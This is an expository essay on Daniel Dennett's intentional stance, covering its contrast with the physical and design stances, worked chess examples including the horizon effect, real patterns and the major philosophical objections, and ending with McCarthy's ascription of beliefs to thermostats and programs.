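# Dennett's intentional stance as a tool for predicting, designing and trusting machines

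## The physical, design and intentional stances

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The person predicting works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method and defended it for most of his career. He meant it to cover people, animals and machines. Engineers, mathematicians and researchers who study language models (neural networks trained to continue text) have since used it for their own purposes.

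The intentional stance addresses the practical problem of predicting a machine whose workings are too complicated to follow. Dennett's original example, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), was a chess-playing computer from its opponent's point of view. He judged the best chess programs of the day too complex for even their designers to predict by working through the program, but an opponent who hopes to win still has to anticipate the machine's replies.

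Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned the idea into a step-by-step procedure. He titled his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, and in 1996 he explained the idea again for general readers in *Kinds of Minds*.

### Aboutness and intending

"Intentional" is an unfortunate technical term in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the capacity of a mind or mental state to be about something or to represent it. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, but the word goes back to medieval philosophers, who likened thinking of something to aiming an arrow at it.

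To distinguish aboutness from intending to act, Dennett asks whether a driver who hit a bridge abutment meant to kill himself or had fallen asleep. That question concerns intention in the everyday sense. A person who recognises a horse as it comes into view doesn't do so on purpose, but the recognition is still about a horse. If the person mistakes the horse for a moose, the state is about a moose, even though no moose is there. Aboutness matters for prediction because what people do next depends on what they take the animal to be.

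Dennett's standard for aboutness is so low that even a lock and its key have the crudest form of it. In 1971 he capitalized "Intentional" to distinguish the technical sense from the ordinary one, but he later dropped the capital. Calling a chess program an intentional system therefore means claiming that one can predict it by attributing to it states that are about things, such as the position of a rook. The claim leaves open whether the program does anything on purpose, in the sense that matters when we blame a driver.

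### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

A person who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A dropped alarm clock falls as a stone would, and only physics can be used to predict what the clock will do if it is pumped full of liquid helium. In principle, one could also predict a chess computer's move by tracing the incoming energy through its circuits until it printed its reply, though Dennett calls that labour pointless and herculean. Because the stance assumes only the laws of physics, it can in principle be used to predict any kind of failure (Dennett sets quantum indeterminacy aside as a minor complication). In practice, its predictions go wrong because the user lacks the measurements or the time. People mostly reserve it for breakdowns with one obvious cause, as when a computer has no power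 or is full of flood water.

Someone taking the design stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is for, ignoring its materials. Dennett gives the example of a digital alarm clock of an unfamiliar make. He can look at the buttons, press a few, and expect a loud noise in the morning without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. He must assume that it has the design it appears to have and that it will not malfunction. For a more accurate prediction, he can descend to the level of the gears, still without asking what metal they are. To predict the chess computer's move from this stance, one needs to know the program and follow its instructions to the designed reply. One can also do this at different levels, treating the machine as a set of parts that generate strategies and test consequences, or as a set of transistors and switches.

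No one can predict a breakdown from the design stance, unless the product was designed to fail after a certain time. Someone who knows only what a clock is for cannot tell that its spring is about to snap. People constantly accept this risk, even when their safety is at stake, as when they step into a lift they have never used before.

A chess player who takes the intentional stance can ignore the program as well. The player needs to know the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has about the state of the game. The player then works out the most rational move and predicts it. As in the design stance, the player assumes that the machine will work as designed. The player also makes the rationality assumption, that the design is good enough for the machine to do what is sensible given its beliefs and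 desires.

The intentional stance adds a new source of error, which is bad design. If the programmers left a flaw in the way the program handles endgames, it will blunder there even though nothing has malfunctioned, and an opponent who considers only its goals and information won't foresee the blunder. Predictions may also fail because the predictor is wrong about the program's information or goals, because the position has no single best move, or because the predictor is worse at chess than the computer and doesn't find the move it will play. Dennett admitted in 1971 that such predictions are "very precarious", but he credited program designers with the fact that the predictions came true often enough to be useful.

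Dennett also applies the intentional stance to the alarm clock, half in jest. He treats it as a servant who understands when to wake its master, notices when the time has come and keeps its promise. This adds nothing, since the design stance is already enough to predict what the clock will do, but one might explain the clock to a child this way.

Each extra assumption therefore makes prediction faster but riskier. On Dennett's 1971 account, the intentional stance is worth using when we have reason to think the design is good and when prediction from physics or design is impractical. A person can switch between stances. An opponent can treat a machine as a rational agent, the engineer who redesigns it can treat it as a program, and the repairman can treat it as hardware, without contradicting one another.

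### The procedure

Dennett states the method in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. If we treat the mouse as rational, it ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, because both are in plain view. It also ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat, so we predict that it will go right. Dennett points out that this prediction doesn't depend on maze experiments or on knowing how the mouse was raised.

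These steps rely on the word "ought", and *True Believers* gives rules for applying it. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. The rule is restricted to interests because people don't form beliefs about everything they could learn. Dennett could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room he occupies, but he normally has no belief about it. The rule attributes somewhat too much, since everyone forgets things, and it doesn't cover false beliefs. Those need a separate explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he seems to see a snake, that he is in a bar and that the stool is within a yard of him. Dennett suggests that fewer than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside the rule,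 but he doubts that anyone could count beliefs, so the figure isn't meant literally.

To attribute desires to people, one starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. One also attributes to a system desires for whatever it believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Most of the basic human desires do not apply to a chess program, so its goals have to come from the purpose it serves. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett holds that all real goals ultimately come from the situation of a living thing that protects itself. He adds that when the stance works, it does so whether or not the attributed goals are genuine.

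Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other. We cannot say which truths are relevant to a system's interests before saying what its interests are, and a man who stands under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. Dennett recognized this circularity and accepted it. For living things, we can limit it by relying on their evident need to survive, the regularities in what they do, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well.

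### What counts as an intentional system

An intentional system is any system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance. In 1971 it was enough that attributing beliefs and desires sometimes helped to explain and predict the system, but by 1981 the predictions had to be reliable and plentiful. What the system is made of has never mattered, and Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system predictable in this way, "whatever its innards".

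An obvious objection is that everything will qualify as an intentional system. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. Dennett rules the lectern out because these attributions add no predictive power. His audience already knew it would do nothing, and he chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A thermostat barely qualifies. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but an engineer who understands its mechanism can predict its behaviour without them.

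An engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat, but Dennett denies that it is therefore an intentional system only for people who know less. He argues that adopting the intentional stance is a free choice, while how well it would work is an objective fact that rests on what he later called real patterns in behaviour.

Dennett changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what calling something an intentional system implies. In 1971 he did not claim that intentional systems really have beliefs. One could speak of "belief-analogues" instead and make the same predictions. In 1981 he argued that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system that the strategy reliably predicts. This is a much stronger claim, and a person can use the four steps without accepting it.

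### Design with and without a designer

Dennett left it unclear whether someone who adopts the design stance has to think about a designer. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found support for both answers in his writing. In some passages he treats the maker's intentions as irrelevant, since one can buy an old flat-iron to use as a doorstop or anchor a boat with a mainframe computer. Elsewhere he explains the stance through reverse engineering, which involves reconstructing the original engineers' reasons, and he writes of "Mother Nature" as the designer of living things.

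Their remedy is to split the design stance in two. In the teleological design stance, the person making the prediction assigns a purpose to the object and functions to its parts, without assuming anything about anyone else's intentions. For example, investigators of a gas explosion may conclude that a light switch functioned as a detonator, though nobody designed it to be one. In the intentional designer stance, the person assumes that some other rational agent assigned the functions. Someone who takes this stance towards an electric buzzer assumes that its designer meant it to make a sound.

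The function we assign to an object can depend on whether we consider only what it is well suited to do or also what its makers believed. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as electric cells, so if we consider only what they are well suited to do, we would call them batteries. The rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, which depends on their makers having believed that the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror.

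Once the two versions of the design stance are distinguished, the physical, design and intentional stances no longer form a sequence in which each assumes more than the last. The teleological version assumes less than the intentional stance, but the designer version assumes more, because it requires both a purpose for the object and a rational agent who designed it. Someone who works out an unfamiliar alarm clock by asking what the manufacturer meant the buttons to do is already attributing beliefs and desires to the manufacturer. Vermaas and colleagues think it truer to Dennett's text to read "knowing how the chess computer is designed" in the same way, as knowledge of what its developers were trying to do.

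The split also eases a disagreement among philosophers. Matthew Ratcliffe held that no one can see nature as designed without first taking the intentional stance. Ruth Millikan held that the intentional stance instead depends on design, because we would be foolish to expect a creature's rationality to last if it had arisen by pure accident. On Vermaas and colleagues' reading, each is right about a different version of the design stance. Their teleological stance still involves one agent, the person making the prediction, because they adopt John Searle's view that functions are always relative to somebody's purposes.

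### Anthropomorphism

Someone who says that a clock remembers or a program wants something may be accused of anthropomorphism. The word is often critical, but it can also neutrally describe attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, whether or not doing so is justified.

Dennett accepted the label of anthropomorphism in 1971 but called his own variety "conceptually innocent". He imagined visitors to a distant planet who predict its creatures from the intentional stance. He argued that they bring only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and need not suppose that the creatures share any human pleasures or foibles, or that they run, sleep or eat. He conceded more in *Kinds of Minds*. Someone who takes the stance towards an organism asks, in effect, "what would I do in its place?", and so treats it as if it were just like us, which he says it is not. On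 the neutral definition, a parent who tells a child that the clock will remember to ring and a chess player who expects the program to want its queen back are both anthropomorphizing, but that does not make either of them wrong.

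## How prediction from beliefs and desires works, and what it shows

### A queen under attack

A small chess position is enough to work through all four of Dennett's steps. The program plays White and has a king on f1, a queen on h1, and pawns on a2, b2 and h2. (The letters run from left to right, the numbers from White's side to Black's.) Its human opponent has a king on c8, a bishop on b7, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The bishop attacks the queen along the long diagonal. It is White's turn, with seventeen legal moves available, and the opponent wants to predict which one the program will play.

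In the first step, the opponent decides to treat the program as a rational player. In the second, the opponent works out what the program ought to believe. It has the position and the rules, so it ought to believe that the bishop attacks its queen, that the black king protects the bishop, and that White has no legal way to block the diagonal. In the third, the opponent works out what the program ought to want. Its purpose is to win, and players value a queen at about nine pawns and a bishop at about three, so it ought to want to keep the queen rather than give it up for the bishop.

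The fourth step is to work out what follows. The queen has seven moves. Five leave it on the diagonal, where the bishop can take it. The sixth captures the bishop, but the black king then captures the queen. The seventh is one square sideways to g1, a dark square, where Black's bishop can't attack it because it can only attack light squares. The opponent therefore predicts queen to g1.

Making this prediction takes a few seconds, and it holds for any competent program on any hardware. But Dennett thinks that in a typical position perhaps only half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering, so the method often narrows the options without picking a single move.

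To make the prediction from the design stance, the opponent would need the program's details: the routine that lists legal moves, the formula that scores a position, the number of moves it looks ahead, and any shortcuts. The opponent would then have to work through the program's steps by hand. If each side has about fifteen moves to choose from, a search that covers two moves by each player ends in 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 50,625 positions, and each needs a score. Shortcuts would reduce that number, but the opponent would have to follow them too. In practice, the opponent would run a second copy of the program with the same settings and computing time.

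Predicting the move from the physical stance would require knowing the circuit layout and the electrical state of every memory cell. Dennett points out that quantum randomness wouldn't spoil the calculation, because small indeterminacies cancel out in a digital machine unless somebody has built in a radioactive randomiser. But the calculation would produce a pattern of voltages, and the physicist would still need to know how the machine encodes its moves to read "queen to g1" from it.

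### The horizon effect

Many older chess programs looked a fixed number of moves ahead and then added up the material. Suppose one of them looks four moves ahead, two of its own and two replies. Its bishop has no escape, and the opponent needs one quiet move to close in and another to capture it. The capture falls on the fourth move, just inside the search, so the program's count comes to minus three, the value of a bishop.

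A sensible player would accept the loss of the bishop and use the spare moves elsewhere. The program instead pushes a pawn that threatens something, so the opponent has to capture it. That exchange takes two moves and delays the capture of the bishop to the sixth move, which the program never examines, so its count comes to minus one. Minus one is better than minus three, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the loss of the bishop is again within the moves it examines, and it gives up a second pawn for the same reason. Once it runs out of such moves, it loses the bishop anyway and is five points down instead of three.

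The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. An opponent who asked only what a rational player would do wouldn't have predicted either pawn move. The machine carried out every instruction as written, and it made these moves because its design combines a fixed search limit with a count of material at that limit. Programmers reduced the problem by making their programs search further when captures or checks were still pending.

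One could try to save the intentional description by attributing a false belief to the program. Its move is sensible if it believes that giving up the pawn saves the bishop. But nothing on the board suggests this belief, and only someone who already knew how far the program searches would think of attributing it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critical essay from the early 1980s, quotes Dennett on the human equivalent. People predict one another's lapses in intentional terms, as when a spectator says that a player will forget about the knight once the queen moves. Dennett thought that such predictions rest on loose generalisations about human frailty, and that giving them rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance.

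### When to change stance

A single wrong prediction is not a good reason to abandon the intentional stance. When someone does something unexpected, Dennett observes, we first suppose that he didn't hear or doesn't know English, or we revise our idea of what he wants. We question his rationality only later. The same order makes sense with a machine. If a chess program gives up a pawn for no apparent reason, its opponent should first check for a trap. If it gives up a pawn whenever it is about to lose a piece, its errors have a pattern that its goals and information don't explain, and the next step is to look at how the program works. If it freezes, or prints a move that its code doesn't allow, the next step is to check the hardware.

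People sometimes make the same change with other people. In Dennett's example, an asylum attendant manages a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant succeeds by knowing how the patient responds, without asking what it would be reasonable for the patient to do.

The choice of stance also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, holds that where predictions conflict, the physical stance overrides the design stance and the design stance overrides the intentional stance. The overriding stance requires more computation, and its predictions carry over to fewer systems. A casual player can tolerate an occasional surprise, but someone who has to be right about every move has reason to study the program before anything goes wrong.

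### Why the predictions come true

The four steps give what a system ought to do. They predict what it will do only if something has shaped its behaviour to fit its goals. A chess program is shaped partly by its programmers, who discard versions that lose their queens. It may also be shaped by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's numbers and keeps the adjustments that win more games. Natural selection shaped the mouse that avoids the cat. None of these processes requires the system to contain a statement of the rule it ends up following. Dennett compares such rules to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to although the bird doesn't represent them.

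In 1981 Dennett wrote that evolution has designed us to believe and want what we ought to. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for readers interested in AI safety, makes the weaker claim that heavy selection pressure makes a system more likely to be coherent, and therefore more likely to suit the stance. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because selection doesn't reward true beliefs as such. Stich gives the example of an animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all food that looks similar. Most of its new beliefs about what is poisonous are false, but it does very well if other food is plentiful.

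Selection also acts only on situations that occur. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that evolved creatures will respond appropriately to at least some of the more common kinds of event around them. The stance is therefore less trustworthy in conditions that are new to a system than in those that shaped it. The programmers of the old chess program may well have tested it on hundreds of games in which the fixed limit did no harm.

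This explains why a system suits the stance, but not how its machinery works. Anyone can open a thermostat and find out, but Dennett admitted in 1981 that nobody knew how the brain worked. Behaviourists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner would say that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a long history of rewards. Others supposed that the brain contains a sentence-like structure for each belief. Dennett expected some loose version of the second idea to prove correct, but he insisted that it was a separate claim, because someone can find the pattern in behaviour without finding a matching pattern in the brain.

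### Real patterns

The word "pattern" is central to this account, and in 1991 Dennett defined it using information theory. His example is a set of six printed rectangles, each ten dots high and ninety wide. The same program produced all six by printing alternating bands of ten black and ten white columns, like a bar code, and then flipping some of the dots at random. The share of flipped dots ranged from 1 per cent in the cleanest rectangle to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

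Transmitting such a rectangle as a list of dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. Dennett borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random when nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it.

In the cleanest rectangle, 1 per cent of the 900 dots, or nine, break the rule. One can describe the rectangle by stating the rule and listing the nine exceptions. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, which is enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so listing the exceptions takes 9 × 10 = 90 bits. Even with some bits added for the rule, the description is far shorter than 900 bits.

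As noise increases, listing the errors this way soon uses up the saving. At 10 per cent noise there are 90 errors, and correcting them takes 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. At 25 per cent the corrections take 2,250 bits. Yet Dennett treats the bar code as real in two rectangles with 25 per cent noise, and he invites doubters to look for themselves.

He can say this consistently because naming the errors one by one is a wasteful code. If a fraction *p* of the dots breaks the rule at random, the best possible code needs on average

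H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits for each dot. Multiplying by 900 gives the fourth column below, which, like the third, leaves out the small cost of the rule.

| Share of dots that break the rule | Errors | Bits to name each error | Bits with the best code | Bits for the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | about 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | about 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 730 | 900 |
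| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 900 |

The best code saves more than nine-tenths of the bits at 1 per cent noise, less than a fifth at 25 per cent, and none at 50 per cent. Dennett says readers have to take his word that the same program printed the rectangle with 50 per cent noise.

A pattern can exist without people noticing it. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of digits in base 16, hardly anyone would see the bars, though the data would be the same. A predictor doesn't have to list the errors either. With 25 per cent noise, someone who bets on each dot using the rule alone will be right three times out of four. A rival might find some order in the errors and be right more often, but would have to do much harder calculations. Both could get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found a real pattern.

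Dennett gets from dots to beliefs by using the Game of Life, a grid of on and off cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of cells move across the grid, and in principle one can assemble them into a working computer that plays chess. One estimate puts such a machine at about ten trillion cells. A viewer who knows only the rule can calculate the next chess move by updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, while a viewer who knows that the machine is playing chess can predict the move by working out White's best option. Nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is exact, so treating the machine as a chess player saves work even for someone who has all the facts.

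### The Martian and the thermostat

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a case that tests this claim. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict every human movement from particles alone. We would be as simple to them as a thermostat is to an engineer. If they never needed to attribute beliefs to us, perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who lack their skill at physics.

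Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker buy General Motors shares by telephone. They can calculate in advance how his fingers will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what all those movements have in common doesn't understand why the ones he made affected the market.

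He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate every turn and braking manoeuvre on the way. He can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

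Dennett concedes that the story has a flaw, because the Martian is competing with the human and so already treats at least one human as having beliefs. Dennett uses this to argue that any being that observes, predicts and communicates has to take the intentional stance towards itself. A defender of physics could point out that the Martian still gets every event right and, with enough calculation, could also run through all the other ways of ordering the shares. But he would end up with a very long list and no account of why its items belong together. Dennett's argument shows that physics alone leaves out a useful way of grouping events, but it is a further step to say that the groups are beliefs.

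The thermostat, which an engineer can predict without attributing any beliefs to it, marks the other end of the scale. "A switch closes below 20 degrees" is as short as any account of what the device wants and believes, and it predicts just as much, so attributing beliefs saves no work. (John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had engineering reasons for crediting thermostats with beliefs all the same.)

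The content of these supposed beliefs is also thin. Dennett points out that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to that equipment instead. One can attribute to it only a belief that some *A* is too *F*, and its state concerns a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler.

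He then improves the thermostat piece by piece. It gets an eye to recognise people shivering, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and leaves fewer things that its internal states could plausibly be about. Attributing beliefs to it also starts to save work, because we can no longer describe its behaviour briefly as that of a switch. Dennett finds no point in this series at which real representation suddenly begins.

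### From predictable to believing

The best-known objections to Dennett are to his stronger 1981 claim that anything whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block credited it with the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. He was mainly arguing against the idea that conversation can prove intelligence, but the example applies equally to belief. We could predict the machine's behavior by treating it as having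 beliefs, even though Block thought it had none.

Dennett answers that nobody could build such a machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a hundred-word conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. He argues more generally that a small increase in what a system can handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a finite system that copes with the real world must have some compact and flexible way of representing it. Predictability is therefore good evidence about the internal workings of the systems we are likely to meet.

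Block had anticipated the point about size. He was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a valid example for that question. Dennett's 1981 claim is also about what believing is, so he can't dismiss the example just because it is impractical. His own earlier examples make the difficulty worse. Stich recalls two imaginary robots that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth copies Mary's internal processes, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. Dennett held that attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its behaviour equally well. The lookup table is an extreme version of Sally. If it doesn't count as a believer, inner workings matter at least enough to exclude it.

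### Real, as-if and borrowed intentionality

John Searle objected that Dennett had blurred a distinction everybody understands. A person who says "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, while someone who says the lawn is thirsty means only that it behaves in some ways as if it were. Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that if as-if cases counted, everything would have a mind, including water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill by the easiest route.

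Dennett had already discussed a similar example in *True Believers*. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, which helped to explain how to protect a water pump. Dennett calls his examples a motley collection that may include "outright frauds", but he refuses to sort them into real and as-if believers because, he argues, the sorting would either never end or have to be ended by decree. He prefers to ask how much we gain by treating each system this way, and we gain far more with people than with lightning.

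This doesn't quite meet Searle's point. The two ends of a gradual series from thermostats to people can still be really different, just as a bald man differs from a hairy one. Dennett accepts that the difference in degree is enormous, but he denies that a state needs anything beyond its role in guiding behaviour to be about something. Searle thought it does need something more, and that each of us knows this from our own thirst. More predictions of behaviour won't settle the matter, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

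A blog post that shares the title of Dennett's book, *The Intentional Stance*, applies the distinction to chess. An opponent who assumes that the computer simulates a player's moves without having a player's beliefs will predict its moves just as well. This is right, and Dennett said much the same in 1971 when he allowed people to speak of belief-analogues instead of beliefs. It counts against his stronger claim of 1981, because successful prediction gives no reason to prefer "it wants to win" to "it plays as if it wanted to win". Dennett would reply that the two descriptions differ only in wording.

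A more specific objection is that a machine's aims are borrowed from people. The marks on a shopping list are about milk only because the person who wrote them was thinking of milk. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the original intentionality of the writer's thoughts. On this view, a chess program's aim of winning belongs to its programmers, just as the list's meaning comes from its writer.

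Dennett answered with another story in *The Intentional Stance*. A man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to look after the capsule in which he will hibernate. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers for centuries without supervision, so he gives it the ability to form its own plans. By the objector's standard, all the robot's aims are still borrowed from the man. But Dennett argued that we are in the robot's position, since our own bodies and brains came about because they helped genes to survive, so if borrowed aims aren't real, ours aren't either.

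Critics reply that natural selection has no aims to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection involves no foresight, and concludes that purposes can arise from a process that had none. The story shows that an aim isn't disqualified just because it came from outside, but it doesn't show that every machine's aims are as real as the robot's. The robot protects something and has to keep itself going, while the chess program does neither. Dennett later held that real goals come from the situation of living things that protect themselves. On that view, the program's wish for checkmate is closer to the shopping list.

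### Irrational believers

Stich attacks the rationality assumption, arguing that if the stance attributes only the beliefs and desires a system ought to have, it can't describe ordinary mistakes. In one example, he buys lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little change. Stich concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. In another, an astronaut sets his controls wrongly because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. The objection also applies to desires, since a man with a severe allergy to chocolate can still want the chocolate bar at the checkout.

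The problem is more serious when we have to judge responsibility. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. The data on his desk logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But proving the implication required a theorem that a mathematician discovered six months after the accident. A perfectly rational believer accepts everything that follows from its beliefs, so by the ideal standard Oscar ought to have known, even though nobody would blame him for not knowing.

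Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings to the problem of human irrationality. The stricter is that the method fails when people are irrational, and there is "no coherent intentional description" of a person who really contradicts himself. Stich answers that there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. In the softer reply, we can start from perfect rationality and correct for known human weaknesses, as long as the ideal remains the framework. Dennett had doubts about this too, and compared building a fixed level of error into the theory of belief to adding a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves.

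In a later essay, *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett returned to the lemonade seller and asked what the boy believes as he hands over the coins. If he believes he has given the right change, he must be wrong about either the coins in his hand or the subtraction, and several explanations fit equally well. Dennett concluded that there may be no definite answer. *True Believers* likewise holds that when a person is irrational, there is sometimes no fact of the matter about which beliefs they have.

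The softer reply is good enough for prediction, and it describes how a sensible opponent treats a chess program whose weaknesses are known. But it gives up the idea that rationality alone generates the predictions. Stich would drop the ideal entirely. On his account, we understand others by comparing them with ourselves, so a mistake baffles us unless it is one we might make. This fits the horizon effect rather well. We can easily describe a player who overlooks a knight in terms of belief, but it is harder to describe a program that way when it throws away pawns to push a loss beyond its search depth.

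### Useful fiction or mild realism

Some of Dennett's early statements suggest that an attributed belief is a useful fiction. Stich quotes him as calling beliefs "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. By 1991 Dennett was calling his position mild realism and comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. No one can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it has an objective location, and calculations that use it work. The comparison didn't do much to settle whether beliefs are real, since Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions and Fred Dretske that they are perfectly real.

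Among Dennett's rivals, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Dennett answers Rorty by pointing to astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Against Fodor and Churchland, he argues only that their claims go well beyond the evidence.

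Mild realism has an odd consequence, which Dennett accepts. Suppose that Brown and Jones have each worked out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Both do well over the years, and each writes off a few failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Dennett holds, Jones's account may be as good over the long run, and there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs was really hers. Donald Davidson, who was otherwise close to Dennett, had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. But thermometers with different scales don't disagree about whether water will freeze. (Researchers have since proved a related result about goals, that behaviour alone doesn't determine them.)

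Realists find this too weak. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it remains unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system counts as a good instance of a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This prevents interpreters from reading beliefs into a system by inventing an elaborate enough code.

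Stich raises a different objection. Dennett conceded that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Yet the puppets would be exactly as predictable as before. Stich argues that if we would then stop calling them believers, our ordinary idea of belief must include something about what goes on inside a believer, which neither a useful fiction nor a pattern in behaviour can supply. Dennett ended *Real Patterns* by leaving the choice between the labels "instrumentalism" and "realism" to anyone who still found them helpful.

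## Designing and specifying machines in terms of beliefs and goals

An opponent can predict a chess program's moves from its beliefs and desires but cannot change the program, while engineers decide what goes into it. From the late 1970s, some engineers used the vocabulary of belief and desire to describe and repair programs, and later to write them. An engineer who names a component "beliefs" can say where the program's beliefs are, which Dennett could not do for people, but still has to show that the name is accurate.

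### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) distinguished legitimate ascriptions of belief to machines from useful ones. An ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thought that such an ascription is perhaps never logically required, even for humans.

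McCarthy's thermostat meets the standard of legitimacy but barely meets that of usefulness. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when the room is a degree below. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about anything else, including its own beliefs. He admitted that he insisted on ascribing beliefs to the thermostat partly "as a provocation". The one benefit he claimed is that the three beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. But a rule that mentions only temperatures and signals to the furnace would apply to all of them just as well.

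The heating in McCarthy's own house makes a better case for describing machines in terms of beliefs. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat that the water was. Neither thermostat was wrong. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Asking about beliefs distinguishes wrong information from a failure to act on correct information, and a plumber would look for these faults in different parts of the system. For the same reason, McCarthy would say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows that the room is too cold.

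He also gave reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. Simulating the program may be far too slow, as it is for Dennett's chess player. We usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and no finite number of simulations will establish a general statement about its behaviour. Ascribing beliefs can help with repairs too, which Dennett's chess player didn't need to make. The designer probably had beliefs and goals in mind, so someone looking for a fault can first work out which belief is false and then search for the code that produced it.

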